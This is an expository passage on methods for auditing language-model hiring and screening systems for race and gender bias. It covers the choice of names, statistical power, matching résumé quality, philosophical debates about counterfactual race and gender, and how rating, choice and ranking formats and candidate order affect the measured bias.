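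Names also convey age, religion and foreignness. Barbara and Harper are both on Gaddis's list of White names, but most readers would guess that Barbara is decades older. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues report in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (2023) that Americans were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a White one. Ghekiere, Martiniello and colleagues found in *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin* (2025) that respondents in nine European countries generally judged people with minority names to be more religious, poorer and less fluent in the national language. An employer may have legitimate reasons to care about fluency or the right to work, so an auditor who uses such names should state the applicant's fluency and right to work in both applications.

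Names can also signal class, which is harder to control for. An auditor who wants to isolate race can choose Black and White names that people associate with the same class, but this assumes that the perception of race does not itself cause the perception of class. Alternatively, she can use names that signal both race and class, because real applicants called DaQuan suffer the penalty whichever association produces it. (Some philosophers doubt that race can be separated from class at all.) Using such names seems reasonable for an audit of a hiring system, as long as the auditor describes her result as an effect of the names. *Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) found that class-related naming patterns strongly affected how people perceived Black names but had little effect on how they perceived White ones, so the choice of Black names needs the most care.

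### How many names and how many résumés

Even names from the same group differ in what they convey. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely among names of the same race and gender. An auditor who compares five Black names with five White names therefore measures the effect of only those ten names. To extend the result to other names, she needs to know how much the effect varies between names.

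Suppose that the effects of individual names within a group have a standard deviation of $\tau$ points. With $m$ names in each group, the choice of names alone gives the measured gap a standard error of

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points, the standard error is 1.3 points with five names per group and 0.6 with twenty. With five names, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to which names the auditor happened to pick. Submitting each name on a thousand more résumés would not reduce the standard error, because the number of résumés does not appear in the formula.

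Gaebler and colleagues used twenty combinations of first and last name for each group. They used a statistical model to find the names in North Carolina's voter register most strongly associated with each race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names per group. They allowed for differences between names in their analysis and repeated it leaving out each name in turn, but they acknowledge that using only five names per group limits what they can conclude about any one name.

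Adding more names of the same kind would still not represent all Black applicants. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. The usual test does not directly measure how a system treats Black applicants called Joshua or Kayla, whose race the system would have to infer from something other than their first names.

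Vohra and Ravikiran combined 40 names with 12 basic profiles to make 480 job applications, which still represent only 12 careers. Combining every name with every profile gives all groups identical qualifications. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, they used only some of the combinations, and the Black names happened to be paired with weaker applications. The raw results showed a disadvantage of 0.32 points for Black names, which shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications.

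### Checking that the system perceives the attribute

The measured effect shrinks when the system misses some of the signals. If a system deducts 3 points from applicants it identifies as Black, but recognises only 60% of the Black names in the test, scores will shift by an average of 1.8 points.

Surveys of people give only a rough idea of which group a language model will associate with a name, and recognition can vary greatly between names that look equally suitable. Ghekiere and colleagues chose both Sarah Bokungu and Serge Tandia as Congolese names for their Belgian survey. About 78% of respondents identified the intended region of origin for Sarah Bokungu, compared with 13% for Serge Tandia.

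Gaebler and colleagues directly checked whether each model recognized the intended groups by giving it the edited applications again and asking for the applicant's race and gender instead of a rating. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Most of the failures were nonsensical answers or refusals from weaker models, so they do not show that those models misread the names. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run this check, and they note that weak recognition of the names might explain why they found smaller effects than an earlier audit.

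The auditor should ask in a separate session, since a question about race could influence the rating that follows. She can also ask about class, age and nationality to learn what else the model associates with the names. The answers show what the model can infer when asked, but it may not make the same inferences when rating a candidate. A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the model can't identify the group even when asked, a score shift of zero is no evidence of fair treatment.

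An embedding model cannot answer questions, so the auditor can instead train a simple classifier to predict the intended group from the model's vectors. Gaebler and colleagues did this to measure how much their redacted applications still revealed. The auditor should use the vectors that the system ranks on. If an earlier stage removes names, a classifier trained on the full résumé will predict the group even though the ranker never receives the names.

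### Keeping the qualifications the same

An auditor who replaces only a name can verify the change by comparing the two texts. Unintended differences are more likely when a language model writes the versions. If the auditor asks for the résumé of a 30-year-old man and then for that of a 58-year-old woman with the same background, the model may write that he "led" a project and she "supported" it. A lower score for the woman could then be a fair response to a weaker résumé, and the bias would be in the model that wrote it.

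Yashwant and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model write a neutral résumé first, then telling it to add the sign of identity to that text while preserving the skills and experience. To test for gender bias, the auditor should put a man's name on one copy of the neutral résumé and a woman's on another, then compare those two. Comparing the woman's version with the unnamed original would mix the effect of gender with the effect of having a name at all.

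Instructions do not guarantee that the model obeys, so the auditor has to measure any drift in the qualifications. Yashwant and colleagues propose the statistic

$$\Delta_{\text{qual}} = |s(\text{variant}, \text{job}) - s(\text{base}, \text{job})|$$

where $s$ is the same similarity score that ranks the candidates. This check is circular, because $\Delta_{\text{qual}}$ is simply the size of the score shift that the audit is meant to explain. A large value could mean that the writer changed the qualifications or that the ranker is biased. A small value is no more conclusive, since a stronger résumé could offset a penalty for the name.

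To check that a pair differs only in the intended respect, the auditor should not use the audited system's scores. She can mask the signs of identity in both versions and compare the remaining text line by line, or have a program extract the job titles, dates and skills and confirm that they match. If the wording differs, she can ask people, or an unrelated model, to judge the masked versions without knowing which is which. Pairs that fail should be rewritten before anyone sees their scores, so that the results cannot influence which pairs are kept.

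Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using models from different families to write the résumés and to judge them, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. The risk is greatest when a model has rewritten only one of the two versions. If the man's version is a real résumé and the woman's is a model's rewrite of it, higher scores for the model's own style will look like a preference for women. Using a different model as the judge reduces that effect, and rewriting both versions in the same way should remove most of it.

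### How the quality of the résumés affects the result

Even a perfectly matched pair can mislead an auditor who sees only decisions. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 about experiments on human employers. Heckman (1998) wrote in *Detecting Discrimination* that such experiments can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

Suppose that employers call back applicants they judge to be worth at least 70 points. Their judgement is the value of the résumé plus a component that the researcher cannot observe, such as a guess about whatever the résumé leaves out. That component averages zero in both groups and follows a normal distribution, but its standard deviation is 5 points for group A and 10 for group B. The callback rates would be:

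| | Résumé worth 65 | Résumé worth 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% | 84% |
| Group B, no penalty | 31% | 69% |
| Group B, 5-point penalty | 16% | 50% |

With no penalty against group B, the group appears to be favored if the researcher sends weak résumés and disfavored if she sends strong ones. A weak résumé reaches 70 only with a large upward deviation, and large deviations are more common in group B. With a 5-point penalty against group B, the weak résumés show no gap.

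Neumark (2011), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to recover the penalty when the researcher has sent résumés of different quality. In the bottom row of the table, the better résumé moves group B from one standard deviation below the cutoff (16%) to exactly the cutoff (50%), and group A from one standard deviation below to one above. If the better résumé adds the same number of points in both groups, group B's standard deviation must be twice group A's. The weaker résumé therefore falls short of the cutoff by one of A's standard deviations in group A and by two in group B. The penalty is the difference, which is one of A's standard deviations. The better résumé adds two of them, so the penalty is half of what it adds, or 5 points.

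The method assumes that employers value a better résumé equally in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped applicants with African-American names less. A larger standard deviation could explain this, but so could employers giving Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which is itself discrimination. A researcher who varies several qualifications can partly test the assumption, because if it holds, each qualification should give the same ratio of standard deviations.

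Software removes much of the difficulty, since the auditor can often read the score itself. If the system returns only decisions, a simpler version of the problem remains. Take a system with a cutoff of 70 that deducts 3 points for a woman's name. Résumés that score 90 under a man's name never flip, because 87 still passes. Those that score 71 always flip. If the scores are spread evenly from 60 to 80, the résumés between 70 and 73 flip, which is 3 points out of 20, or 15%. The flip rate could therefore be 0%, 15% or 100% for the same system with the same bias. In general, with a cutoff $c$, a penalty $d$ and a share $F(x)$ of résumés scoring below $x$, the flip rate is

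$$F(c + d) - F(c)$$

An auditor who wants to know how many real applicants the bias affects needs résumés with the same spread of quality as the real pool. If she only wants to know whether a bias exists, she should use mostly résumés near the cutoff, which she can find by submitting résumés of varying quality and noting where the decision changes. A set of similar résumés, like the CVs with five to seven years of experience, is risky for either purpose because nearly all of them may fall on the same side of the cutoff.

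The set should also include candidates who don't qualify, as Yashwant and colleagues advise. Suppose the system adds 3 points for a man's name instead of deducting 3 for a woman's. Candidates who pass without a name will pass with either one, so an audit limited to them will find no difference in decisions. The bonus changes decisions only for candidates who score between 67 and 70 without a name, because it lifts them over the cutoff.

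Heckman and Siegelman's original problem can recur if a language model's ratings vary more from run to run for one group's names than for the other's. The two groups could then have the same average score but different pass rates, and which group passed more often would depend on the quality of the résumés. Neumark had to infer the standard deviations from callbacks, but an auditor who can see the model's scores can measure the variation directly by submitting each version repeatedly.

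## Whether gender or race can be changed while all else is held fixed

An auditor who changes a name and keeps the qualifications the same assumes that an applicant's gender or race is separate from her qualifications. Some legal scholars and philosophers argue that gender and race consist partly of the things an auditor keeps fixed, such as the schools people attend and the careers open to them. If they are right, an auditor can measure how a system responds to a name but can't call the result the effect of gender or race.

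### Race and gender as social positions

The statistician Paul Holland raised a simpler doubt in 1986, arguing that race cannot be a cause in an experiment because nobody can change a person's race and leave her otherwise the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards this as a practical difficulty that researchers can work around. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and is given a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan. Correspondence experiments similarly change an applicant's apparent race on paper.

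Kohler-Hausmann's own objection concerns what race is. On the constructivist view, people created racial categories through slavery, segregation and immigration law, and these categories do not follow biological divisions. Skin colour and names became the signs by which others recognise them. On this view, race is a position in society, together with the opportunities and expectations that come with it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that a researcher who changes only the sign, and calls the result the effect of race, treats race like freckles. An employer who disliked freckles would be irrational, but that would be no reason for a civil rights law.

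In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a related argument against the causal diagrams behind definitions such as Kusner's. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can change without changing the others. In the Berkeley admissions example, modularity lets an analyst imagine women applying to mathematics as often as men do, with gender otherwise unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what gender is, much as Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, Catholicism would be a different religion, and being Catholic might no longer have the same effects.

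The modularity argument is about whole categories. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass, and that a researcher could easily describe such a person to an employer and record the reaction. Similarly, editing one application does not change what gender means in society. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to path-specific fairness, which requires a separate causal path from gender to each feature of a career, than to simply measuring the effect of a name swap.

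Kohler-Hausmann has another argument that does apply to a single application. Suppose a researcher wants a Black and a White applicant to appear equally educated, so she gives each a high school diploma. Given the history of segregated schooling, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. If the researcher names the same mostly White school on both applications, the Black applicant becomes an unusual case, and the employer may draw conclusions from that. Naming an integrated school doesn't solve the problem if the city has hardly any. For gender, her example is a man and a woman who apply with identical résumés and wear identical skirts. Even though the skirts are identical, whether rejecting the man is discriminatory depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear.

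Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue more generally that making two people the same in one respect makes them different in another. In their main example, a prosecutor reads that two arrestees, one Black and one White, have no earlier arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest, the clean record will be surprising only for the Black arrestee. A career break can work the same way in hiring, since many employers would find it less surprising on a woman's résumé than on a man's.

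The auditor still has to choose what to hold fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that Nora would have been admitted to a college had she not been Latina. On a standard philosophical account, the claim is true if, among the imagined worlds where she is not Latina, she is admitted in those most similar to ours. But a world where she has the same test scores may differ from one where she has the same family, and she may be admitted in only one of them. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that choosing between such worlds involves a value judgement, which the people running the analysis should state and defend.

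They also suggest that only a biological view of race fits the counterfactual method, since sceptics deny that races exist and constructivists define race by its place in a social hierarchy. That conclusion is hasty, because several defenders of the method accept that race is a social construct.

### Testing the perception of race instead of race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace the trait with other people's perception of it. The employer becomes the subject of the experiment, and the researcher changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, starts the treatment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's schooling and work history came earlier, so the perception cannot have affected them and the researcher may hold them fixed. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge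 a limitation of this approach, which is that it does not hold the employer responsible for anything that happened to the applicant before that moment.

They also need to assume that it makes no difference how the perception came about. This is doubtful for language models, which may respond differently to a name than to a stated gender. An auditor who tested both could get two different results and have no more reason to treat one than the other as the effect of perceived gender.

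Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that perceiving someone's race is not separate from perceiving everything else about that person. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who is moving her lips and waving a stick. Sometimes the woman has a pointed hat and warts, and sometimes she doesn't. The people who see the hat perceive a witch casting a spell, rather than a woman with a stick who is also a witch. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to regard a push as violent when a Black man did it.

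Language models make this argument concrete, because a model's internal representation of a word depends on the words around it. The numbers that represent "career break" can change when a man's name is replaced with a woman's. A name swap is still meaningful, but the effect it measures includes any change in how the model treats the rest of the page. An auditor looking for bias would normally want to include that change.

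The objection is stronger against matching Black and White names on perceived class. If perceiving race includes making assumptions about class, an auditor who does this removes part of what she set out to study. She may have a good reason to do so, such as testing whether the system penalises Black applicants whose names do not suggest poverty. But that reason depends on a view about which kinds of unequal treatment matter, and she should say so instead of presenting the choice as a purely statistical correction.

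### Treating race as a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct and divide it into elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change all of these elements together, but a researcher can vary one by exposing an employer to a particular cue, or can compare people within one racial group who differ in a single element.

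Kohler-Hausmann replies that the metaphor assumes each stick has the same effect whatever happens to the others. If a name matters because of how it combines with the other sticks, its effect may change when the neighbourhood or school changes. This is a fair criticism, but an auditor can check whether it applies to a piece of software by submitting every combination of two names and two neighbourhoods.

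In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), Weinberger raises a different objection, that Sen and Wasow do not explain which elements belong in the bundle or why changing one of them tells us anything about race. If people had not associated the names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with race, the experiment would have tested only the effect of the names themselves.

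### Changing a signal and leaving the category alone

Weinberger therefore describes the name as a signal. The researcher sets it to the value it would have had if the applicant had belonged to the other group, and observes the response. He compares this to the art market, where authenticity is valuable only because of social conventions. A researcher who wants to know whether authenticity affects price cannot turn a genuine painting into a forgery, but she can list it as one and see what buyers offer. The painting is still genuine, just as the applicant with a new name is still the same person.

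Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. She points out that the effect of capes on pedestrians would not explain what a Royal is. Weinberger agrees, but thinks that lending a commoner a cape would be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. This seems right, because one can find out that people treat a group differently without first explaining what makes it a group or why the treatment is wrong.

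Weinberger concedes that the facts alone do not always show what to change. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, which suggests the cause was his sex. A woman married to a woman would have lost hers, which suggests the cause was his sexual orientation. Both comparisons are correct, and choosing between them requires a view of what sex discrimination is.

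Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out what it would take for a name swap to measure the effect of race itself. They describe a person at two levels, as one might describe an object as red or, more precisely, as crimson. If a bird pecks at anything red, one can say that it pecked because the object was red or because it was crimson. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, but that causes no trouble as long as every change from a red shade to a blue one affects the bird in the same way. Race is similarly a summary of more detailed features, such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. For two résumés that differ only in name, the audit measures the effect of race if

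$$P(C \mid do(\text{Race}_1)) - P(C \mid do(\text{Race}_2)) = P(C \mid do(\text{Résumé}_1)) - P(C \mid do(\text{Résumé}_2))$$

where $C$ is a callback. For this to hold, the résumé must contain everything about the applicant that affects the decision. That is easier to guarantee for software, which receives only the file, than for an employer who may look the applicant up. It must also be true that every detailed change that amounts to a change of race has the same effect on callbacks, at least approximately. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency, and they accept that a constructivist may doubt whether changing a name alone is equivalent to changing race.

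### One résumé under several edits

An invented example shows how much depends on this condition. Anna applies for an engineering job. She has a degree from a women's college and eight years of experience. She took a two-year break to look after a child and belongs to a women's engineering society. The system gives 5 points for each year of experience and 5 for having led a team, which Anna has not done. It deducts 2 points for a woman's name, 3 for each appearance of the word "women's", and 4 for a career break. Anna scores 40 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 28.

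| Edit | What the new version contains | Score | Score shift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | "Daniel" for "Anna" | 30 | +2 | Does the system respond to the name on this application? |
| All explicit signs | Also a mixed college and a general engineering society | 36 | +8 | Does it respond to signs of gender when the career is the same? |
| All gendered items | Also no break, with graduation two years later | 40 | +12 | Does it also penalise a career pattern more common among women? |
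| Alternative life history | Also ten years of experience and a post as team leader | 55 | +27 | How would it score the man she might have been? |

Changing only the name on a résumé is the easiest edit to make, but it produces the most unusual applicant. If the résumé lists a women's college, a model might still take "Daniel" for a woman, because hardly any men have degrees from such colleges. On Weinberger's account, the auditor should change the college too, since a man would have listed a different one. Mossé and colleagues assign a résumé to the group that most people with that résumé belong to, and by that rule it is unclear whether changing only the name changes the applicant's gender at all.

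Changing all the explicit signs of gender makes Daniel believable, but the auditor must decide what counts as an equivalent. A mixed college of similar standing is a reasonable substitute for a women's college. The women's engineering society is harder to replace, because women formed such societies as a minority in the profession and men have no real counterpart. Substituting a general engineering society removes the sign of gender, but it may also remove evidence that Anna mentored younger engineers.

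The break could count as a sign of gender or as a fact about the applicant's experience. An auditor who thinks employers may consider breaks will leave it in and report a shift of 8 points. An auditor who thinks penalising breaks is a way of penalising mothers will remove it, and must then account for the two years. Moving the graduation date keeps the applicant's experience at eight years and gives a shift of 12 points. Filling the gap with work raises her experience to ten years and gives a shift of 22 points. The auditors agree about how the system works but disagree about which differences between men's and women's careers an employer may hold against an applicant.

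The alternative life history corresponds to Kusner's definition, and the figure of 27 depends on a guess that Anna would have led a team if she had been a man. Someone else might guess that he would have taken the same break, or chosen another profession and never applied. A defender of the definition would say that one of these guesses is correct, even if nobody can find out which. A constructivist would disagree, because a person who had grown up as a boy, with different expectations and opportunities, would not be Anna with one characteristic changed.

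In this example, the effects of the explicit signs add up. The name accounts for 2 points, the college for 3 and the society for 3, as one would expect from the bundle account. Now suppose the system deducts 4 points for a break under a woman's name but 9 under a man's. Daniel then scores 40 − 6 − 9, or 25, and the name-only edit lowers the score by 3 points. On a résumé without a break, the same edit would raise it by 2. Both results are correct, but an auditor who tested only résumés with a break, like Anna's, would wrongly conclude that the system generally prefers women's names.

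If a break should count equally whoever takes it, the system discriminates against men by scoring Daniel lower. But someone who thinks women face more pressure to take breaks might consider it reasonable to hold a break against them less. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly argue that when prosecutors charge White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with identical records, this shows discrimination only if identical records should lead to identical treatment.

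### What the auditor can claim

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but says this is because most people believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. Without such a shared belief, as in the audit with the skirts, people would disagree about what the result meant.

Her account of the verdict is convincing, but it does not undermine the measurement. Let $r$ be the rest of the application. The quantity

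$$s(\text{Daniel}, r) - s(\text{Anna}, r)$$

compares the system's response to two documents, and anyone with access to the system can calculate it without a theory of gender. The same is true of every other edit in the table, once someone has written the second document. An auditor may therefore report that replacing women's first names with men's raised scores by 2 points on average for applications of a certain kind. Calling this a response to gender requires evidence that the names signal gender and that nothing else they convey explains the result.

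The scores give no more reason to say that the system deducts 2 points for being a woman than to say that it deducts 8, 12 or 27. All of these edits, except perhaps the one that changes only the name, turn Anna's application into a man's. Because they have different effects, this system fails the test of causal consistency. Submitting thousands more applications would make each figure more precise but would not show which one is the effect of gender. The auditor can follow Kasirzadeh and Smart's advice by stating, before she sees any scores, which parts of the application she will treat as belonging to gender and why an employer should be free to consider the rest.

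## Choosing how the system is asked to judge candidates

Once the pairs are ready, the auditor has to decide what kind of judgment to ask the system for. A language model can rate each application separately, answer yes or no, choose between two candidates or rank several, and the same model may appear biased in one format and unbiased in another. If an employer already uses the system, the auditor should copy the employer's format, instructions and number of candidates per request. Researchers who test a language model that no employer has configured have to choose these settings themselves.

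### Ratings and yes-or-no decisions

Rating each application separately gives the auditor a score difference for every pair that no other candidate can influence, but models use only a few of the available scores. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The models used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of their ratings were multiples of five. The researchers calculated that the scale was equivalent to one with only 7 to 12 equally used levels. Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), good answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and worse ones scored only slightly lower.

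Rounding can hide a small bias or exaggerate it. Suppose a model behaves as if it deducted 2 points for a woman's name and then rounded to the nearest five. A résumé worth 86 under a man's name and 84 under a woman's gets 85 both times, while one worth 88 and 86 gets 90 and 85. If the résumés vary enough in quality, about two in five will shift by 5 points and the rest won't shift, so the average gap will still be close to 2. With a few similar résumés, the auditor could find an average gap anywhere from 0 to 5.

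A yes-or-no answer discards much more. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six formats on 210 résumés, fifteen for each of 14 jobs in India. For each job, one résumé met the requirements exactly, seven lacked one to three required qualifications, and seven had one to three extra qualifications. Four language models judged each résumé 20 times. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgement fell when three required qualifications were missing.

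| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The comparison slightly favors the 0-to-100 scale, because any fall in the average counts, and random variation would produce a fall about half the time. Even so, 13 or 14 falls out of 14 are far more than chance would produce. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, yet it shortlisted the candidate every time. A model that shortlists a candidate with or without three required qualifications will probably also do so under either name, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the name has no effect.

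An auditor also cannot reliably work out the yes-or-no answers from the scores. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions. The best cutoff ranged from 53 to 73, and for two of the models it had a balanced accuracy of only about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. A fourth format, a checklist of qualifications, gives the employer more detail but was also unreliable. The models consistently detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26% to 87%.

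Roy and colleagues tested the effect of names mainly on the 0-to-100 scores, so their results do not show whether that effect depends on the format. Surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes made no significant difference overall. In a parallel test with American names, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored some groups differently from others, but the other three models showed no significant differences.

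### Choosing between two candidates

Asking a system to choose between two candidates can turn a tiny difference in assessment into a decision. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs from the same occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

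When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, the gap almost disappeared. Women averaged 8.65 out of 10 and men 8.61 in the preprint Rozado (2025), and no individual model showed a significant difference. Neither result is the model's "true" bias. An employer who interviews everyone rated at least 8 would see little effect, while one who has the model choose between similar finalists would select noticeably more women. Rozado acknowledges that his CVs, which language models wrote, were closely matched in quality, and this makes it much easier for the name to affect the choice.

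Ties explain part of the contrast between the two formats. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs when it rated them separately. When it compared the answers directly, it almost always picked one, although it could declare a tie.

Comparisons also introduce order effects. The models Rozado tested picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, a larger imbalance than the one between women and men. But all four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second candidate, and two of them chose the better-qualified candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. One of those two was Nemotron-3-Ultra, whereas a smaller Nemotron model that Gondara and colleagues tested strongly favoured whatever came first.

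The remedy is counterbalancing, or putting each candidate in each position equally often. Suppose Emma and James have identical CVs, and a model picks the first-listed candidate regardless of name in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, it responds to the names and picks Emma nine times out of ten.

| Order | Emma chosen | James chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Emma first | 98% | 2% |
| James first | 18% | 82% |
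| Average of both orders | 58% | 42% |

An auditor who always listed James first would conclude that the model strongly prefers men. Averaging the results from both orders correctly shows a preference for Emma, who wins 58% of the time. She would also win 58% of the time if the employer listed candidates in random order. But the average understates how strongly the model responds to the names, because the order decided most of the choices. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) uses the same figures to make this point about models' preference for text written by other models. To estimate how strongly the model responds to the names, the auditor can count only the choices that went to the second-listed candidate. Emma received 90% of these, or 18 for every 2 that James received. This assumes that the model either follows the order completely or ignores it.

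If the model can state how strongly it prefers one option, the auditor can separate the two effects with less trouble. Gondara and colleagues converted each verdict into a number from −2 to 2, positive when it favoured the first-listed option. If $q$ is the preference for Emma and $b$ the preference for first place, the verdicts with Emma first and with James first are

$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b$$

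Therefore $q$ is half the difference between them, and $b$ is half the sum. In their data, $b$ was −0.33 for two models and +0.89 for the third.

When the two CVs differ, the auditor should swap both the names and the order, which takes four requests per pair. Rozado used two, swapping only the names. This is enough to balance gender, because each gender appears once with each CV and once in each position, but the effect of a CV's quality can't be separated from the effect of its position. Labels also need balancing, because when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time.

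Forbidding ties also creates a problem when the CVs are identical except for the name. The model has to prefer one, and its choice may reflect little except the order in which they appear. An auditor can measure this by asking the model to compare a text with an exact copy of itself. When Gondara and colleagues ran this test, two of their models declared a tie more than 95% of the time and the third did so 42% of the time. The auditor should permit ties if the system does. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of 18 models, ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win.

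In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid screener should decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. If a system must choose, they propose that it should choose each group's candidate in about half of such comparisons. They found that models did not reliably decline, but their paired résumés described the same qualifications in different words, so the models could also have reacted to the wording, not only to names and positions.

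### Ranked lists

Four candidates can appear in 24 orders. Roy and colleagues tried all of them and found that the strongest candidate was most likely to win when listed last. A Latin square needs fewer orders. It is a set in which each candidate occupies each place once, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC for candidates A to D. This set doesn't balance which candidate follows which, since B comes directly after A in three of the four orders.

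The auditor should also use lists of realistic length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models favored early options more strongly as the number of options grew, though its tasks, which had up to 160 options, were unrelated to hiring. An audit with four candidates per list could miss most of the order effect in a system that ranks fifty at a time.

### Whether ratings and rankings favour different groups

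Audits of language models have disagreed about which groups the models favour. Lukk (2026) suggests in *FairFund-Bench* that the question format explains some of the disagreement. He gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education, under names that signalled four racial groups and two genders. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below White ones. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 places below, a gap that chance could explain, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

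Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. In disguised lists, where the claimants' stories also differed, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The cause of the hardship had a much larger effect. For example, claimants who had lost income through outside events received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused the problem.

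Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They divided 40,726 requests among Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked lists of four with ties allowed. In matched lists, the four applications differed only in the racial group associated with the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In disguised lists, the applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. They also made disguised lists with no racial contrast to see what gaps would arise by chance.

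Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones and women against men, in three formats and three domains. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Their main test, fixed in advance, compared the gap between Black and White names in hiring under ratings and under rankings. The two gaps differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval does not rule out a reversal as large as the published one, so they rely more on equivalence bounds, which show how large an effect the data still allow.

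In the hiring ratings, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher, about half of Lukk's figure, and the bound excludes an advantage above 0.084. In the yes-or-no format, shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The first ranking results were too imprecise to be useful, so the researchers added 600 disguised lists to the original 150. The combined estimate was a gap of 0.008 places, and the bound excludes a gap above 0.052, which is smaller than the 0.067 that Lukk reported. This ranking bound applies only to hiring. In lending and triage, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively.

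The bound is also limited in scope. The main test and the combined estimate concern Black names, but Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black names. On the published figures, a small ranking penalty for Asian applicants remains possible even in hiring.

Vohra and Ravikiran also note that they allowed ties, so the original reversal may be partly due to forcing the models to rank everyone without ties. When they reran the charity appeals on their own five models, both effects went in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They therefore conjecture that something about the appeals themselves may produce the effect.

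The clearest effect in the experiment came from position. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data cannot establish that the position effect is larger. Having the models submit answers through a function call, as automated agents do, made no detectable difference.

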